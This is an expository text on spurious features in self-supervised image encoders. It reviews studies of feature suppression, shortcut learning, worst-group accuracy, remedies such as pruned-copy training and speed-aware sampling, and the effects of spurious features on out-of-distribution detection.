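Researchers call a feature "spurious" if it predicts the label in some data but not in others, like the features that mislead self-training. The usual example is Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting photographs of birds onto photographs of scenery. Most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. A classifier can get most of the training images right from the background alone, and it will then call a duck in a forest a landbird.

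Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that someone classifying habitats from bird photographs would need the background and could ignore the bird. Self-supervised training has no such task, so nothing in it marks the bird as more important than the water in the background. The water may even be easier to learn, because it helps distinguish one photograph from another and survives the augmentations. Two random crops of a duck on a lake will nearly always both contain water, but one may miss the duck.

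Once the network can solve the training task using the background, training does little to make it learn about beaks and feathers. This is called feature suppression. It is a worse problem than the badly trained heads that Shi and colleagues measured, because a new head cannot recover a feature that the encoder has dropped.

### Colour against shape and texture

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) proved in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that InfoNCE allows feature suppression. In their model, several independent features generate each image, and each feature is uniformly distributed over a sphere. If colour and shape are two of these features, an encoder that outputs only the colour has perfect alignment, because both views of an image share a colour, and perfect uniformity, because the colours cover the sphere evenly. It therefore reaches the lowest possible loss without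 representing shape. An encoder that represents shape can reach the same loss, so the loss doesn't favour either encoder.

Real colours don't fill a sphere, so the theorem shows only that suppression can happen. To test whether it does in practice, Robinson and colleagues trained 33 SimCLR encoders with different settings on Trifeature, a set of images that each have one of ten colours, one of ten shapes and one of ten textures. Encoders with a lower loss were better at colour but worse at shape and texture. They also pasted copies of a handwritten digit over photographs from STL-10. A lower loss went with better recognition of the digit and worse recognition of the object behind it. These results qualify Wang and Isola's finding that better alignment and uniformity go with more useful features.

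Encoders trained at a high temperature represented colour well and shape and texture badly, and those trained at a low temperature did the reverse. A low temperature gives more weight to hard negatives. If the network already uses colour, these are images of the same colour, which it can separate only by shape or texture. But Robinson and colleagues also proved that when all the images in a comparison share a feature, minimising the loss discards that feature, so in this model harder negatives only change which feature is suppressed.

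Their remedy, implicit feature modification, makes the comparison harder for whichever features the network currently uses. It moves the positive's embedding away from the image's embedding by a small amount ε and moves every negative towards it by the same amount, which changes the loss to

ℓ_ε = −log [ exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) / ( exp((s⁺ − ε)/τ) + Σ_i exp((s_i + ε)/τ) ) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity of the positive and s_i that of negative i. Take the earlier example, with a positive at 0.8, negatives at 0.3, 0.1 and 0, and a temperature of 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the positive's probability falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and the loss rises from 0.60 to 0.80, so the network still has something to gain from learning a further feature. Training uses the average of this loss and the ordinary one.

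On Trifeature, the combined loss improved results for colour, shape and texture together at all three temperatures tested. The gains were smaller on ordinary data, where MoCo v2's accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes rose from 80.4% to 81.1%. On lung scans, the share of variation in a breathing measure that a linear model could explain rose from 0.566 to 0.615. None of these tests on real images broke the link between a spurious feature and the label, so they are only indirect evidence of robustness.

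### Matching fish by the people holding them

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in published encoders by tracing the similarity of two embeddings back to pairs of regions in the two images. For ImageNet photographs of fish, the similarity in SimCLR and Barlow Twins came from the people in the pictures and hardly at all from the fish. They attribute this to random cropping, since a person in the middle of a photograph appears in most crops and is enough to match them.

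They then trained linear classifiers on 16 kinds of fish and tested them on the photographs that contain people, where a person's presence no longer helps to identify the fish. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR, from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins, and from 86.2% to 84.2% for a supervised network. SimCLR therefore lost slightly more accuracy than the supervised network.

The shortcut an encoder learns depends on its training method. CLIP, which learns from captions, matched garbage trucks partly by a text logo in the corner of the image. Adding a logo to every picture lowered CLIP's accuracy on trucks from 85.0% to 80.5%, but SimCLR's only from 74.8% to 74.5%.

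### Five datasets and their worst groups

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, apply the augmentation graph from the previous section to spurious features. The background now plays the part that the domain played there. Measuring the links by a classifier's error rate, as Shen and colleagues did, they found that augmentation changes the class more easily than the spurious feature:

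| Dataset | Change class only | Change spurious feature only | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour, linked to gender) | 10.4% | 3.7% | 2.8% |
| Coloured digits | 31.6% | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| MetaShift (animals, linked to surroundings) | 16.3% | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Waterbirds | 25.3% | 11.2% | 7.8% |

To see why this is harmful, suppose a view keeps both the type of bird and the background with probability 0.6, changes only the bird with probability 0.25, only the background with 0.1, and both with 0.05. By the same calculation as for the clocks and butterflies, the bird pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.4 and the background pattern 0.7. Leaving out the coordinate that all images share, a waterbird on water sits at (0.4, 0.7) and a landbird on land at (−0.4, −0.7). A classifier that separates these two with the widest margin weights the coordinates 0.4 and 0.7. A waterbird on land,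 at (0.4, −0.7), scores 0.16 − 0.49 = −0.33, so the classifier labels it a landbird.

In this example, a probe trained equally on all four combinations would use only the first coordinate and make no mistakes. Hamidieh and colleagues trained their probes on such balanced data, but the probes still failed. They trained SimSiam from random weights on each dataset and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of class and spurious feature. On Waterbirds it was 48.3%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. The encoder had probably represented the birds themselves poorly, perhaps partly because Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images.

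If rare combinations in the pretraining data caused the problem, making them more common should help. Hamidieh and colleagues tried matching the proportions of the validation data ("balancing"), discarding images from the large groups, and repeating images from the small ones. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Original data | Balancing | Discarding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
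| CelebA | 77.5% | 75.8% | 77.8% | 81.6% |
| Coloured digits | 75.4% | 66.7% | 64.8% | 70.1% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 38.5% | 46.2% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-10 with an added cue | 43.4% | 35.1% | 29.0% | 24.0% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 51.3% | 48.8% | 48.0% |

No strategy helped on all five, and the losses were much larger than the gains. This fits the theory, in which augmentations link groups regardless of their size. There may also be a simpler cause, since discarding images leaves less to learn from and repeating a few adds nothing new.

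### Pruning one of the two encoders

Hamidieh and colleagues' method, LateTVG, changes the positive pair inside the network. One view goes through the encoder as usual, the other goes through a copy whose last layers have had their smallest weights set to zero, and training pulls the two embeddings together. The method assumes that the late layers hold the high-level features, including spurious ones, and that this pruning mostly damages what the network has learned about rare examples, which then have a higher loss and count for more in training. Pretraining needs no labels for the class or the spurious feature.

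| Dataset | SimSiam | SimCLR | SimSiam, pruned copy | SimCLR, pruned copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 76.7% | 83.1% | 82.2% |
| Coloured digits | 80.7% | 81.7% | 83.1% | 83.8% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 45.5% | 79.6% | 59.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with an added cue | 43.4% | 36.5% | 61.4% | 40.4% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 43.8% | 56.3% | 55.4% |

(The coloured-digit baseline is 80.7% here and 75.4% in the rebalancing experiment.)

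Worst-group accuracy improved in all ten comparisons. These results use the best settings for each dataset, though, so a developer who can't measure worst-group accuracy may gain less. The evidence also only partly supports the explanation. In the new encoders' feature space, groups that share a class were more strongly linked on every dataset, but on Waterbirds the link through the background hardly weakened (44.9% to 44.6%).

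### Sampling the images that the network learns slowly

The rebalancing experiment assumed that the images in the rare groups were already known. In *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023) estimate group membership from learning speed during training. They used a version of CIFAR-10 in which most images of a class share one kind of corruption, such as a type of noise. During SimCLR training, the features of an image's two views became similar sooner for images that followed this pattern than for those that broke it.

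Their method therefore tracks s_i, a running average of the similarity between the two views of image i, and samples the image with a probability proportional to

h(s_i) = max(0, s* − γ(s_i − s*))

where s* is a threshold set near the slow end of the data and γ is a constant. With s* = 0.5 and γ = 2, an image at 0.4 gets a weight of 0.7, one at 0.7 gets 0.1, and one at 0.8 is left out for the time being. The table gives accuracy on test images in which the corruption says nothing about the class. Guessing would score 10%.

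| Method | 95% of training images follow the pattern | With speed-aware sampling | 99.5% follow the pattern | With speed-aware sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 44.1% | 48.0% | 23.0% | 24.2% |
| Barlow Twins | 47.8% | 51.5% | 22.1% | 25.1% |
| SimSiam | 21.2% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 14.7% |
| DINO | 52.8% | 54.7% | 30.3% | 32.9% |

The sampling helped every method by 1 to 4 points, far less than the correlation had hurt them. SimSiam did worst by a wide margin. Its lack of negatives can't be the whole reason, because Barlow Twins and DINO don't use them either.

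The gains on real data were similar in size. In CelebA, where only 2% of the men are blond, the probe's recall of blond men rose from 37.2% to 38.9%. For chest X-rays from the oldest patients, its recall of scans with no findings rose from 31.6% to 34.8%.

These two studies can't show why this resampling helped consistently when the other kind didn't, because they used different datasets and Zhu and colleagues trained their probes on the same skewed data as the encoder. Speed-aware sampling also adjusts its weights throughout training instead of using fixed proportions.

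### Finding the spurious part of a pretrained embedding

Most developers start from a pretrained encoder. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) tested whether developers can remove background information from its embeddings after training. They measured how much each embedding dimension depends on the bird's pixels and on the background pixels, then kept the dimensions that depend most on the bird. With a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, keeping 100 of the 2,048 dimensions raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.2% to 67.7%.

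The same selection barely changed DINOv2's score, which went from 88.5% to 88.6% with the best 700 numbers. Because individual numbers in its embedding mix information about the bird and the background, Darbinyan and colleagues trained a linear map that splits the embedding into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. A probe on the 20 main directions of the bird part scored 94.0% with DINOv2 and 81.7% with the ResNet-50. Probes trained on data without the correlation scored slightly higher, at 94.6% and 82.9%.

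So the features contained information about the bird, but an ordinary probe didn't use it well. However, the method needs a background label for every training image, which developers tend to lack.

### Larger encoders in 2025 and 2026

The most direct recent test is in *A²* by Rammohan, Ha and Vondrick (2026). They trained linear probes on frozen DINOv2 features and measured worst-group accuracy. Only the results in the third column use labels for the spurious feature, which deep feature reweighting needs to train the last layer on balanced data. Spawrious contains four dog breeds whose usual backgrounds change at test time.

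| Dataset | Small DINOv2 (21 million parameters) | Giant DINOv2 (1.1 billion) | Giant, with group labels | Giant, on selected crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.7% | 92.8% | 96.4% | 95.3% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 71.7% | 77.7% | 89.9% | 79.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 25.0% | 52.4% | 73.9% | 64.6% |
| MetaShift, cats and dogs | 56.0% | 76.8% | 74.2% | 76.6% |
| MetaShift, eight animals (worst class) | 63.2% | 75.9% | 76.6% | 70.8% |

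Scale clearly helps, and the largest model comes close to solving Waterbirds. On the harder version of Spawrious, it averages 79.7% accuracy but is right only about half the time on one group.

Larger models nevertheless placed less of their attention, the weight a vision transformer gives each image patch, on the object. In the last layer of the smallest DINOv3, 76.7% of the attention on Waterbirds images fell inside the box around the bird, against 57.7% for the model with 6.7 billion parameters. Rammohan and colleagues therefore use the small model to select two crops and the largest to embed them, which gives the results in the last column. Cropping helped on three datasets, but the full image worked better on the eight animals, where the surroundings at test time were new.

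High scores on these benchmarks may overstate how robust the encoders are to spurious features. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) suggests that large models do well on Spawrious because their pretraining data contain so many dogs. Some self-supervised encoders also do poorly. In *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025), probes trained on one random image per breed scored 68.1% with DINOv2 and 31.8% with MoCo v3, compared with 25% for guessing.

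Newer remedies change the augmentations. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses an image generator to make four copies of each training image with different backgrounds. If the copies serve as positive pairs, the two views no longer share a background.

### What this does to a detector

A detector built on features that represent the background may flag a duck in a forest as out-of-distribution even though the reference data contains ducks. It may also accept an animal absent from the reference data because the animal is standing in a pond like the ones in that data.

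There is good experimental evidence for the second mistake. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) defined "spurious OOD" inputs, which have a familiar background but contain none of the familiar classes, and found that detection got much worse as background and label became more strongly correlated in the training data. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 detectors on five such datasets, mainly with a ResNet-50. The table gives AUROCs on three of the datasets.

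| Familiar classes | Unfamiliar images | Classifier's highest probability | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds and waterbirds | Scenery | 62.3% | 90.2% | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| City and country cars | Typical backgrounds and objects | 38.5% | 91.8% | 91.1% | 97.4% |
| Blond and other hair | Bald men | 46.0% | 57.8% | 54.5% | 61.6% |

The classifier's probability scored below chance on the last two, so it tended to rate a typical street scene as more familiar than a real test image of a car. Distance scores did far better on birds and cars but were not much better than chance on bald men, who differ from the familiar faces only in the relevant feature.

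SPROD, proposed by Zohrabi and colleagues, also measures distance, but to several averages per class. It first classifies the training images by the nearest class average. The misclassified images, which probably have unusual backgrounds, form their own groups. SPROD then reassigns every image to the nearest group within its class and recomputes the averages, so that a waterbird on land has an average near it. This also targets the first mistake, because a familiar bird in a rare setting no longer has to lie close to an average dominated by water. Fine-tuning the encoder on the skewed data generally made detection worse.

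These experiments don't isolate the effect of self-supervised training. But the fish example suggests the same risk for SimCLR, whose features for a photograph of a person holding an unknown fish could easily be close to those for photographs of familiar fish.

A detector can also depend on something no human would notice. Kauffmann and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour detector working on the raw pixels of product photographs from MVTec relied partly on high-frequency noise. When they switched to a better image-shrinking method that smooths this noise away, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. PatchCore, which compares features from a pretrained network, also got worse, with its F1 score falling from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring the input kept both detectors' F1 scores at 0.93 or above after the switch.
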